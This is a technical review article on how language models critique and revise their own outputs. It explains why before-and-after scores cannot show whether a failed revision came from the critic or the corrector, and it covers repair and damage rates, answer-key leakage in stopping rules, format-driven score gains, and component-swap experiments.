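# Separating critique from correction when language models revise their own work

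## How self-revision works and where it can fail

In self-revision, a large language model (a program trained to generate text) looks for faults in its own output and then rewrites it. Developers use self-revision for essays, mathematics and computer code, and for agents, which are models that work through a task in steps with tools such as a web browser. Each round produces three things. The *action* is the first attempt, which may be an answer, a program, a reasoning step or an agent's move. The *critique* states what is wrong with the action, where and why, and sometimes suggests a fix. The *correction* is the revised action. The model that writes the critique is the *critic*, and the model that writes the correction is the *corrector*. Often one model does both.

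Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, trained a model to write, criticise and rewrite interactive web pages, and tested every page in a real browser. One draft, a page showing an audit timeline, lacked an event binding, the code that connects a user's click to its effect. The model's revision still lacked the binding and failed the browser check. The critique had recommended adding it, but the corrector left it out. Another correction written from the same critique added the binding and passed. Someone who saw only the failed final page couldn't tell whether the corrector had ignored good advice, the critic had missed the gap, or the critic had noticed that the feature didn't work but blamed other code.

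On a second page, a set of search-result tabs, a check also failed before and after revision, but this time the error was in the critique. The critic recommended changing some type-matching code, but the page was missing the result counts that the task required. The corrector made the recommended change, and the counts were still missing. *Attribution* means establishing which part of the loop caused a failure or an improvement, and it requires more evidence than the final page.

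### The Self-Refine loop

Much of the later work builds on a procedure that Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, tested on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models are long out of date, but Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, still call the procedure the canonical example of revision-based correction. The procedure uses a single model $M$ with three prompts and no extra training. In the equations below, $\|$ means that one text follows another in the model's input.

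The model first answers the task $x$:

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

A second call, with its own prompt, then produces a critique of the current draft:

$$c_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

The prompt contains worked examples. Madaan and colleagues chose them so that the critiques would be "actionable", meaning they contain a concrete step likely to improve the output, and "specific", meaning they point to particular phrases to change. For instance, given a program that added the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the model criticized the brute-force method and proposed the formula n(n+1)/2.

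A third call writes the correction. Its input holds every earlier draft and critique as well as the latest pair:

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, c_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, c_t)$$

The history is meant to help the model avoid repeating old mistakes, but it also makes faults in the correction harder to trace. The critic receives only the task and the latest draft, while the corrector also receives every critique and earlier draft. From the second round on, a fault could therefore come from the newest critique, an older one, or the wording of an earlier draft.

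The loop ends when a stopping rule $\text{stop}(c_t, t)$ is met, either after a set number of rounds (at most four in these experiments) or when the critique contains a stop signal such as a high enough score. Normally the last draft is the output. For acronyms and dialogue, where a new draft could improve on one quality and get worse on another, Madaan and colleagues instead used the draft with the highest total score from the model itself. One acronym scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25 over four rounds. So the critique guides the rewriting, and it can also determine whether any rewriting happens and which draft becomes the output. If the critic wrongly approves a first draft, the loop may stop without producing a correction to inspect.

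A correction can reach the right answer even when the critique before it contains an error, as a worked example from the mathematics prompts shows. In the problem, twenty dozen cups cost 1,200 dollars less than half a dozen plates at 6,000 dollars each, and the task is to find the price of one cup. The faulty program sets the price of a cup equal to that of a plate and returns 6,000. In the critique, which Madaan and colleagues wrote by hand, they go through the code block by block, approve the lines about plates, and rightly reject the line about cups. But they then say that one cup costs 1,200 dollars less than all six plates, which would make it 34,800 dollars. The correction instead treats that sum as the price of all 240 cups and divides to get the right answer, 145 dollars. A corrector that followed the critique exactly would have given the wrong answer.

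### Three ways in which critique and correction merge

In a *merged loop*, the model writes its critique and correction in one stream of text, or people judge the two only by their combined result. Merging takes three forms, and a system can have more than one.

A model can critique and correct its work within a single generation. In *ReFlect*, Huang (2026) had two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, pause their reasoning every three steps to go through a five-point checklist in the same output. Huang audited 100 of these checks and found that 90 were formulaic notes that flagged no issue. The checks changed an answer in one of 60 runs with Qwen and in none of 60 with Llama. Huang blames the use of one stream of text for both the reasoning and the audit. That conclusion may be too broad, since it rests on two models from 2024 and one checklist. Whether or not Huang is right, attribution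 is difficult because a continuous stream is hard to divide into distinct steps afterwards, as *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) points out. An analyst may therefore be unable to tell where the critique stops and the correction starts.

Some self-revision prompts don't require a written critique. The self-refinement prompt in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the model its draft, asks for a careful review, and then asks directly for an improved final version, so the model never has to write down any fault it finds. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, call this direct refinement, as opposed to methods with an explicit feedback stage.

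When critique and correction share one growing context, the critique is a separate text, but the corrector reads it next to the failed attempt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that failed attempts in the input lowered performance by 10–20% across 11 models and 8 reasoning tasks and pulled new answers toward structurally similar errors. Neither outside feedback nor successful self-verification was enough to remove the effect. A correction can therefore fail even after a good critique, because the old mistake is still in the context. To deal with a related problem, Meng and colleagues placed the list of defects before the old page in the corrector's prompt, because otherwise the model tended to copy its earlier output and ignore the critique.

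The third form keeps the critique and the correction as separate texts but scores them together. The usual measure is the *whole-loop score*, the difference in quality or accuracy between the action and the final correction. This single number doesn't separate the quality of the critique from that of the correction. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar objection to Reflexion, a method in which an agent reflects on a whole attempt after it ends, because a single mistake midway is then criticized as heavily as a hopeless strategy.

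Self-Refine belongs here, and its shared history puts it under the second form as well. This is easy to overlook because its critiques come from a separate call with its own prompt, which for the code-readability task even includes an instruction not to fix the code. Separating the critique makes attribution possible, but someone still has to compare the critique with the action and the correction with the critique. Cai and colleagues define critique and revision as distinct operators, yet still conclude that this family of methods does not control whether the diagnosis is reliable.

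Checks from outside the model help with part of this. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), almost every new system in its corpus now bases its critique on an external signal, such as running the code, retrieving documents or calling a solver. A failed test is good evidence that something is wrong but, as Cai and colleagues note, it does not by itself show which part of the attempt caused the failure or what to try next.

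### The trace and the failures it can expose

What an analyst needs is a record that keeps the parts apart and linked. An *action-critique-correction trace* is the tuple

$$(x,\; y_0,\; c,\; y_1)$$

that is, the task, the action, the critique and the correction, each stored as its own item. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, build a record of this kind for agents. An expert model labels each turn of a weaker agent as correct or incorrect, and for each incorrect turn it writes a critique and a corrected action. Systems in use often store more than this, such as test results, but the four items are the minimum.

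*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem in which Google's PaLM 2 has to put *hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone, credulity* in alphabetical order. The model correctly places *credulity* first and *hypochlorite* second, and sorts the two words that begin with "p". At step 4 it joins the pieces but leaves out *hypochlorite*, giving *credulity, phone, ponderosa*. At step 5 it still gives the right answer, with all four words.

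So the action has to include the steps as well as the answer. This case is not unusual. Tyen and colleagues collected 300 solutions to logical-deduction problems, of which 45 ended in the right answer. Annotators found a mistake in 294 of the 300, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers were reached through faulty reasoning.

Suppose the omission had carried through to the model's answer, making it *credulity, phone, ponderosa*. A good critique would be: "Step 4 has lost *hypochlorite*. Put it back after *credulity*." The table gives invented examples of seven ways the revision could still go wrong.

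| Failure | Critique | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error missed | "All the steps are right." | credulity, phone, ponderosa |
| Error wrongly located | "Step 2 leaves out a word." | credulity, phone, ponderosa |
| Cause misdiagnosed | "Step 4 has *phone* and *ponderosa* the wrong way round." | credulity, ponderosa, phone |
| Unsuitable fix proposed | "Step 4 has lost *hypochlorite*. Add it at the end." | credulity, phone, ponderosa, hypochlorite |
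| Good critique ignored | The good critique above | credulity, phone, ponderosa |
| Good critique badly carried out | The good critique above | hypochlorite, credulity, phone, ponderosa |
| Correct work damaged | The good critique above | credulity, hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone |

All seven answers are wrong, as the first attempt was, so a scorer that marks only right or wrong records no change for any of them. The wording of the answers also reveals little, because missing the error, locating it wrongly and ignoring the critique all leave the same three words in the same order. A saved critique shows that the critic failed in the first two cases and the corrector failed in the third. The third is a failure of *adherence*, the degree to which the correction carries out the critique.

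Meng and colleagues' web pages provide real examples. Two critiques of a petition page correctly reported that signing was broken. One traced the problem to an error that disabled signing as soon as the dialog opened, and the correction worked. The other asked for a change to how the dialog closed, and the corrector made that change, but signing remained broken. On a page for managing content in bulk, the critic found a missing listener (code that waits for a user's click) but overlooked a second defect, so a correction that followed the critique still failed. On a page of trending topics, the critic rightly asked for visible feedback when a user liked a post. The corrector added it but confused the user's own like with the total number of likes, which broke a working counter.

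Strictly speaking, a revision does damage only when the original action was right as a whole. In the original sorting problem, a critic could notice that step 4 and the final answer disagree, and a corrector could then resolve the disagreement by wrongly deleting *hypochlorite* from the answer. But false alarms are not always harmful. On a chat-sharing page, the critic blamed a hidden checkbox for a fault that did not exist. The corrector adjusted the checkbox and every relevant test still passed, so the final page would not have revealed the critic's mistake.

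Other divisions are coarser. Tyen and colleagues distinguish finding a mistake from correcting the output, and *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detection, localization and correction, on the grounds that the word "self-correction" combines abilities that researchers can measure independently. The finer list is useful because a critic can find the right step and still give the wrong reason or propose a bad fix. Its categories sometimes overlap. In a long program, blaming the wrong line and misunderstanding the fault are often the same mistake, and a single revision can fail in two ways.

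### What attribution is for

The first use of separating critique from correction is to show a developer which part to fix when revision fails. If the critic misses most errors, a better corrector will help little, and the developer should improve the critic or give it an outside check. If the critiques are good but the corrector doesn't act on them, the developer should examine the corrector's prompt or training.

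The second use is to extract reusable signals, either as training data or as notes for later tasks. Zeng and colleagues train agents on the critiques themselves. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025), each stored critique has separate fields for a verdict, an explanation of the specific case, and a broader lesson for similar questions. Although the critic in that system is given the correct answer before it writes, its critiques sometimes still reflected its own misunderstanding.

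Attribution has to be more accurate when critiques are stored for reuse than when a developer is deciding which component to fix. The developer can use rough rates over many traces, where a few mislabelled cases matter little, but each stored critique must itself be correct. The cups-and-plates critique is wrong, yet it would pass any filter that keeps critiques leading to correct answers. A model that later relied on it would calculate the price of a cup as 34,800 dollars.

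## Before-and-after scores and why they do not identify the cause

Most studies of self-revision report only a score for the whole loop of critique and correction, which takes little work because nobody has to read the critiques. These scores vary greatly from task to task, and readers cannot tell why from the scores alone.

In Self-Refine, evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its first ones about three times in four. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems, the same method gained nothing for GPT-3.5 and 0.2 points each for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Madaan and colleagues blamed the critic, because ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. ChatGPT's first answers were wrong on about 25% of the problems, so its feedback must have missed at least three-quarters of the errors, even if every objection in the other 6% of cases was justified.

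Madaan and colleagues then gave the loop an *oracle*, in this case perfect information from the experimenter about which answers were wrong, and the model revised only those. GPT-3.5 rose from 64.1% to 68.9%, ChatGPT from 74.8% to 76.2% and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.8%. Even with the wrong answers identified, ChatGPT repaired only about one in 18, so missed errors can't be the whole explanation. But the oracle showed only whether each answer was wrong, so the scores don't show whether the critiques or the corrections were at fault.

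### The answer key inside the loop

Some early studies reported much larger gains on reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced several of these gains to the rule for ending the loop. In those studies, the experimenters checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the loop if it was right. Otherwise, the model criticized its answer and tried again.

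Huang and colleagues ran the loop with the answer key and then without it. In the second case, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy in percent, with results after two rounds in the last column. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
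| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The stopping signal is thus a hidden component of the loop, separate from critique and correction. It keeps the model from revising any right answer, and on a multiple-choice test it also gives the model another guess whenever the last one was wrong. A reader who sees only the first two columns would attribute its effects to the critic and the corrector.

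Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than corrected a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The prompt probably contributed, since it included the instruction to "find problems with your answer" even when there were none. More neutral prompts still lowered the scores of GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, but GPT-4-Turbo's smallest loss on GSM8K was half a point, or one question out of 200. The paper's title fits the results for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 better than it fits this GPT-4-Turbo result.

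The prompt for the first answer also affects the measured gain. One Self-Refine task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't make clear that the text had to contain all of them, but the feedback prompt had the model check for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with the original prompts, revision raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, the first draft alone reached 81.8%, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%. Most of the apparent benefit of revision had come from giving the model a requirement that the first prompt had left unclear.

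### Where revision helps

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the research up to May 2024 and found similar flaws in other well-known studies. In one experiment with Reflexion, the feedback included whether the answer matched the answer key. In work on removing harmful content, the first prompt didn't ask for a harmless response, which made it easy to improve the response by revising it. Kamoi and colleagues argue that a fair test has to start from the best answer the model could have given with the same information.

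By that standard, they found no convincing case in which prompting alone let a model correct itself on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, and when developers had fine-tuned the model on many examples, often more than 100,000. It also worked on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For instance, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check its list one name at a time.

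Later benchmark results are more favourable to self-revision. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of correction methods across several models. On average, Self-Refine raised scores by 5.3 points on GSM8K and 6.7 on MATH, a harder mathematics test. Reflexion lowered GSM8K scores by 18.8 points without external tools and raised them by 3.4 with tools. Models already trained to reason at length and check their work as they go gained little.

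The largest gain in that benchmark was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the average score rose from 18.6% to 40.7% with Self-Refine. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A starting score below that suggests that the first prompt was weak or that the scorer failed to read many of the answers. In either case, some of the 22-point gain may not come from finding and fixing errors.

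*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compares self-correction across tasks. It helped most clearly on SAT, where the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. All five models improved, by between 3 and 30 points, and revision turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On BBEH, a reasoning benchmark, gains were also larger for subtasks whose answers AI judges had rated easier to verify.

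This supports Kamoi and colleagues' point about easy checking, but the tasks also differed in procedure. On SAT, Stav and colleagues asked the model to revisit and revise its answer without a separate critique. On BBEH and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, they asked for a written critique first. The scores alone therefore can't separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of how easy the tasks are to check.

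Stav and colleagues also counted the answers that changed in each direction. On the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose only from 34.2% to 35.4% after revision. The model changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so it lost more than a quarter of the answers it had originally got right. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, since the questions are very hard, but the overall gain of about one point does not show how many answers changed.

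### How different loops get the same score

A little arithmetic shows what a whole-loop score is made of. Suppose the critic either flags an answer as wrong or approves it, and the corrector revises only flagged answers. Five quantities then determine the result:

- $\text{acc}_0$ is the initial accuracy, the share of first answers that are right.
- $\text{TPR}$, the true positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags.
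- $\text{FPR}$, the false positive rate, is the share of right answers that the critic flags.
- $r$ is the repair rate, the share of flagged wrong answers that revision makes right.
- $d$ is the damage rate, the share of flagged right answers that revision makes wrong.

Wrong answers make up $1-\text{acc}_0$ of the total. The critic flags a share $\text{TPR}$ of them, and revision repairs a share $r$ of those, so repairs add $(1-\text{acc}_0)\cdot\text{TPR}\cdot r$ to accuracy. By the same reasoning, damage subtracts $\text{acc}_0\cdot\text{FPR}\cdot d$. Approved answers stay as they were. The net change is therefore

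$$\Delta = (1-\text{acc}_0)\cdot\text{TPR}\cdot r \;-\; \text{acc}_0\cdot\text{FPR}\cdot d$$

In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) use this identity for a system that revises an answer when the model's confidence in it is low. The arithmetic is the same when a critic flags the answers to revise.

Two hypothetical systems are each tested on 100 problems. Both get 60 right at first, and in both, revision makes 3 of those correct answers wrong. System A's critic flags only 25% of the initial errors, but its corrector repairs 80% of those. System B's critic flags 80% of the initial errors, but its corrector repairs only 25% of those.

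| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, out of 40 | 10 | 32 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 8 | 8 |
| Right answers damaged | 3 | 3 |
| Net change | +5 | +5 |
| Net change with a perfect critic | +32 | +10 |
| Net change with a perfect corrector | +10 | +32 |

Both systems' scores rise from 60 to 65. A perfect critic would flag all 40 wrong answers and none of the right ones. If the repair rates stayed the same, System A would then gain 32 points and System B only 10. With a perfect corrector, which repairs every flagged error and leaves right answers alone, System A would gain 10 points and System B 32. The developer of System A should therefore work on the critic and the developer of System B on the corrector, but the before-and-after scores don't show this difference because they are the same for both systems.

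The projections assume that newly flagged errors are as easy to repair as the old ones. They may well be harder, because System A's critic could be catching only the obvious mistakes, which might also be the easiest to fix. In that case, the projection of 32 is too optimistic.

The identity also helps explain why revision can lower a strong model's score. The more accurate the model is at first, the more selective its critic has to be. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, with about 21 right answers for every wrong one. If the loop revised every answer, spoiling just 5% of the right ones would outweigh fixing all the wrong ones.

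When an answer key decides when to stop revising, $\text{TPR}$ is 1 and $\text{FPR}$ is 0. The damage term disappears and the net change is $(1-\text{acc}_0)\cdot r$, so the repair rate can be calculated from the published scores. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 repaired about 35% of its wrong answers in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, while ChatGPT repaired about 6% in Madaan and colleagues' oracle test. Both used versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, so the repair rate is not a fixed property of a model. One possible reason for the gap is that Huang and colleagues' prompt told the model to find problems, and there was always one to find because the answer key sent only wrong answers back for revision.

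### Counting repairs and damage separately

The simplest improvement on a single score is to report changes in each direction. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, define a *confidence level*, $CL$, as the probability that a right answer is still right after revision, and a *critique score*, $CS$, as the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. Final accuracy is then

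$$\text{acc}_1 = \text{acc}_0\cdot CL + (1-\text{acc}_0)\cdot CS$$

Measuring repaired and damaged answers separately distinguishes a model that changes many answers with no net effect from one that changes hardly any. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, DeepSeek-67B scored 69.8% both before and after revision. It kept 89.9% of its correct answers (its confidence level) and fixed 23.4% of its wrong ones (its critique score), so for every 100 questions it repaired about seven answers and damaged about seven. The smaller DeepSeek-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, also barely changed, going from 47.8% to 47.9%, but this model repaired less than one answer per 100 and damaged less than one.

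GPT-4 Turbo corrected half of its wrong answers on MMLU, but its score still fell from 84.3% to 82.3%. It had started with many more right answers than wrong ones, and it changed 11.6% of the right ones to wrong.

Yang and colleagues found that prompts that raise either the confidence level or the critique score tend to lower the other. With Llama3-8B, a prompt that encouraged confidence raised the average confidence level from 90.9% to 96.2% but lowered the critique score from 29.3% to 14.6%. A prompt that encouraged criticism raised the critique score to 48.7% but lowered the confidence level to 67.8%.

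The effect of such a prompt is especially clear on BoolQ, where each question has only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right. When Yang and colleagues just asked the question again, Llama3-8B changed 30% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones. The critical prompt raised these figures to 62% and 45%, so the model changed its answers more often but was less selective about which ones it changed.

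On most tasks a changed answer can still be wrong, and there the split has a serious limit. In terms of the earlier identity,

$$CL = 1-\text{FPR}\cdot d \qquad\text{and}\qquad CS = \text{TPR}\cdot r$$

The critique score is the critic's ability to find errors multiplied by the corrector's ability to fix them. Systems A and B both have a confidence level of 95% and a critique score of 20%, so this method can't distinguish them either. The name is also misleading, because in the main experiments Yang and colleagues only repeated the question and never asked for a critique.

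It is still useful to count both the wrong answers that revision corrects and the right answers it spoils, because the net change in accuracy does not show how many right answers were lost. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tracked both in 29 open-weight models. Revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 25.5 points, even though it spoiled 19.1% of the answers that had been right.

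The same figures also imply that the model's initial accuracy was below about 63%. If it had been higher, even repairing every wrong answer would not have produced so large a gain alongside that much damage. Tie and colleagues measured 81.6% for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmark. Zhang may have used a different version of the model or a weaker first prompt, or many of the first answers may have been in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

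### When revision only makes an answer readable

To score thousands of responses, researchers use a program that looks for the final answer in each one, for example after a marker. If the program finds nothing, it scores the response as wrong. A model may have solved the problem but reached its output limit before writing the marker. If its revised response is shorter and includes the marker, the score goes up even though its answer did not change.

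Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-4, asking each model to review its reasoning and fix any errors. Their main analysis covers 29 combinations of model, task and prompt. They divide the total change into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} + \Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

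The *content margin*, $\Delta_{\text{content}}$, is the net change among problems where the program could read both answers. The other two parts are the *format margins*. $\Delta_{\text{recovered}}$ counts problems where the first answer was unreadable and the revised one was readable and right. $\Delta_{\text{lost}}$ counts, with a minus sign, problems where the first answer was right and the revised one was unreadable. If both answers are unreadable, both count as wrong and the score doesn't change.

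The table shows some of the results in percentage points. ARC is a multiple-choice science test, and TriviaQA asks short factual questions.

| Model size and test | Total | Content | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 billion, MMLU | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 billion, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 billion, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
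| 0.8 billion, ARC | −4.0 | −4.7 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

The two largest gains in the table come almost entirely from answers that became readable. On MMLU, the 2-billion-parameter model's score rises by 8 points overall but falls slightly among the answers that were readable both before and after revision.

Format can even reverse the sign of a result. Chen and colleagues' original prompts marked the answer's place with a bracketed placeholder, which models sometimes copied instead of filling in. The revision prompt also led to long new derivations that ran past the output limit. With these prompts, revision appeared to lower the 4-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score by 6.8 points. After Chen and colleagues repaired the prompts and raised the limits, revision raised the same model's score on the same test by 1.0 point. Better prompts could also have improved the reasoning, so this comparison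 isn't conclusive, but nearly all of the difference was in the format margins.

Chen and colleagues found another example when they tried IoE, a published prompt that tells a model to keep its answer if it is confident. The method marks the final answer with double hash signs, which Qwen models often use for headings. The researchers attribute the small net losses they saw with IoE to this clash.

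#### Forcing a readable answer

When revision makes an unreadable answer readable, it may also change the answer. To test for this, Chen and colleagues kept the text of both the first and the revised response unchanged. They then added a short phrase such as "Final answer" and restricted the model's next output to an option letter for multiple-choice questions, or to digits and number signs for GSM8K. Every response now had a readable answer. If format explained the gap between the total change and the content margin, most of that gap should close.

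On MMLU, the 9-billion-parameter model's gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. The content margin was 0.8 points, so the gap between gain and margin shrank from 13.7 points to 4.5, a closure of 67%. Across the six cases in which at least 8% of first answers were unreadable, closure ranged from 55% to 85%, with a median of 71%. Chen and colleagues count eight cases in this group, including two in which the gap closed completely, but only 4.8% and 6.3% of first answers in those two were unreadable, below the paper's own 8% threshold.

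Format accounts for most of the apparent improvement in these cases, but probably not all of it. About 5 points of improvement remained on MMLU for both the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models. Some of that could be real reconsideration on problems where the first answer was unreadable. Some could also come from the test itself, because asking a model to complete "Final answer" is a new prompt and may lead it to an answer it hadn't yet reached. Chen and colleagues leave the question open.

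#### Results by model size

The models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters changed between 7% and 20% of their readable answers in five of six tests, and the net effect was harmful in all five. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters rarely changed a readable answer, except on TriviaQA, where revision brought a small real gain, and on code, where they often rewrote programs with little net effect.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the odds of a change in content were about 16 times higher for the small models. The estimate comes from only four models, each a different size. With so few models, even the most extreme possible split between small and large would occur by chance one time in three, so the result describes these four models and does not establish a general law about size.

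They also tried two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Revision raised scores by 8.0 to 27.5 points in five tests, and the content margin was zero every time. But the program could not read between 22% and 49% of the first answers. Hy3 gained the 27.5 points on MMLU, where the program could read both answers for only about half of the questions.

This makes a weakness in the method especially important. A problem counts toward the content margin only if the revised answer is readable too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selects cases by their outcome, so the content margin is not a clean estimate of the effect on reasoning. The excluded problems may be unusual. For example, answers to hard problems are more likely to reach the output limit, and a second look may help most on those problems.

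For the 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the real effect on content could be from 0.7 points, if every recovered answer had been right all along, to 14.5 points, if the model had actually changed its answer in every case. The forced-answer test makes the top of that range unlikely, but Chen and colleagues didn't run it on the two largest models, so the zeros for Hy3 and Nemotron are much weaker evidence than they look.

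### What a whole-loop score can decide

A score for the whole revision loop is the right kind of evidence for a developer deciding whether to turn the loop on. The test has to use the intended task, write the first prompt as carefully as the later ones, and withhold the correct answers from the loop. It should also measure the extra computation. On 150 problems from MATH, Tie and colleagues found that direct answers averaged 791 tokens (the small units of text that models process) and 68.5% accuracy. CoVe, in which a model writes and answers its own checking questions, used 2,019 tokens and reached 75.0%. Whether a gain of 6.5 percentage points justifies two and a half times as much text depends on the application, and on whether using the extra tokens for several fresh attempts would do better.

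Such a developer does benefit when answers become readable, since users can't do much with a response that breaks off early. But a higher output limit or a fixed answer format would probably achieve this more cheaply. Damage may also deserve more weight than repair, because if people have already acted on a first answer, replacing a right one with a wrong one can be worse than leaving an error alone.

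The developer doesn't have to accept every revision. Zhang compared keeping the first answer, always taking the revised one, and revising only when signals from the first response suggested it would help. The selective policy was best in some settings, and a simpler rule was best in others. Chen and colleagues found that selective revision had little potential to improve their models' results. In the most promising case, the 9-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, a confidence rule fixed in advance scored only half a point higher on new questions than the better of the two simple policies.

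To improve the loop, though, a developer needs to know whether errors go unnoticed or unrepaired. Final scores give only the product $\text{TPR}\cdot r$, and many combinations of critic and corrector could produce the same value. Counting how many of the wrong answers the critic flagged would separate the two factors. Kamoi and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the accuracy of error detection directly, and an action-critique-correction trace already contains the verdicts needed to do it.

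A low repair rate could be due to the critic's diagnoses or the corrector's revisions. To find out which, researchers have to hold either the critic or the corrector fixed and change the other.

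## Replacing one part while holding the other fixed

Researchers save a set of actions and reuse them so that they can change one part of the loop at a time. In a critic swap, two critics assess the same actions, and the same corrector revises them using each set of critiques. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the critiques caused the difference. In a corrector swap, two correctors revise the same actions using the same critiques.

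Let $R(c,k)$ be the share of wrong actions that critic $c$ and corrector $k$ repair between them. The two swaps then measure

$$R(c',k)-R(c,k) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(c,k')-R(c,k)$$

Swapping critics is especially informative when one of them is an oracle, $c^*$. Then $R(c^*,k)-R(c,k)$ is the loss due to flaws in the ordinary critic's critiques, and $1-R(c^*,k)$ is the share of errors that the corrector fails to fix even with the right critique.

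Both swaps require the actions to stay the same, which is easy to get wrong. In an example from *Seq@K* (2026), two models received the same programming task and test results. The tests called a function that the task never named, so a model could learn the name only from the feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed its code. Qwen3 Coder Flash never defined the function and at one point resubmitted the same program. But each model was revising its own first attempt, and Qwen's may have been harder to fix, so the comparison only resembles a corrector swap.

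### Telling the corrector where the error is

Tyen and colleagues ran an early critic swap in 2023. They first measured how well models find errors in PaLM 2's step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle. A model had to identify the exact first wrong step or indicate that there was none. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 52.87% when it checked one step at a time, while PaLM 2 reached at most 24.65% on its own solutions. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the errors were, so the errors weren't subtle.

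Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location and had it correct its solutions by *backtracking*:

1. PaLM 2 solves the problem at temperature 0, a setting with almost no randomness.
2. The experimenters look up the first wrong step and delete it, along with everything after it.
3. PaLM 2 writes that step again at temperature 1, which makes its output more varied. If the new step is the same as the old one, it tries again, up to eight times in all.
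4. PaLM 2 completes the solution from the new step, again at temperature 0.

As a control, the experimenters repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen location. The table shows the results in percent. In object tracking, the model has to work out who holds what after a series of swaps, and in the bracket task it has to close a sequence of brackets.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers damaged, true location | Right answers damaged, random location |
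|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object tracking | 43.92 | 20.39 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Logical deduction | 36.86 | 21.57 | 11.43 | 13.33 |
| Word sorting | 23.53 | 11.76 | 11.11 | 15.56 |
| Brackets | 18.06 | 5.16 | 6.82 | 15.91 |
| Arithmetic | 18.04 | 10.59 | 0.00 | 8.89 |

On every task, restarting from the true location of the error produced many more repairs than restarting from a random one. Correction could also harm right answers that followed a faulty step, as in the *hypochlorite* example. Random restarts did fairly well on object tracking, where solutions average only 5.4 steps. In solutions that short, a random restart often falls at or before the first error, so the text kept before it is still sound.

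The sample makes the method look more useful than it often would be. To get the most from the annotators' time, Tyen and colleagues chose 255 wrong answers and only 45 right ones for most tasks. On object tracking, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. With these repair and damage rates, the method breaks even at an initial accuracy of about 87%.

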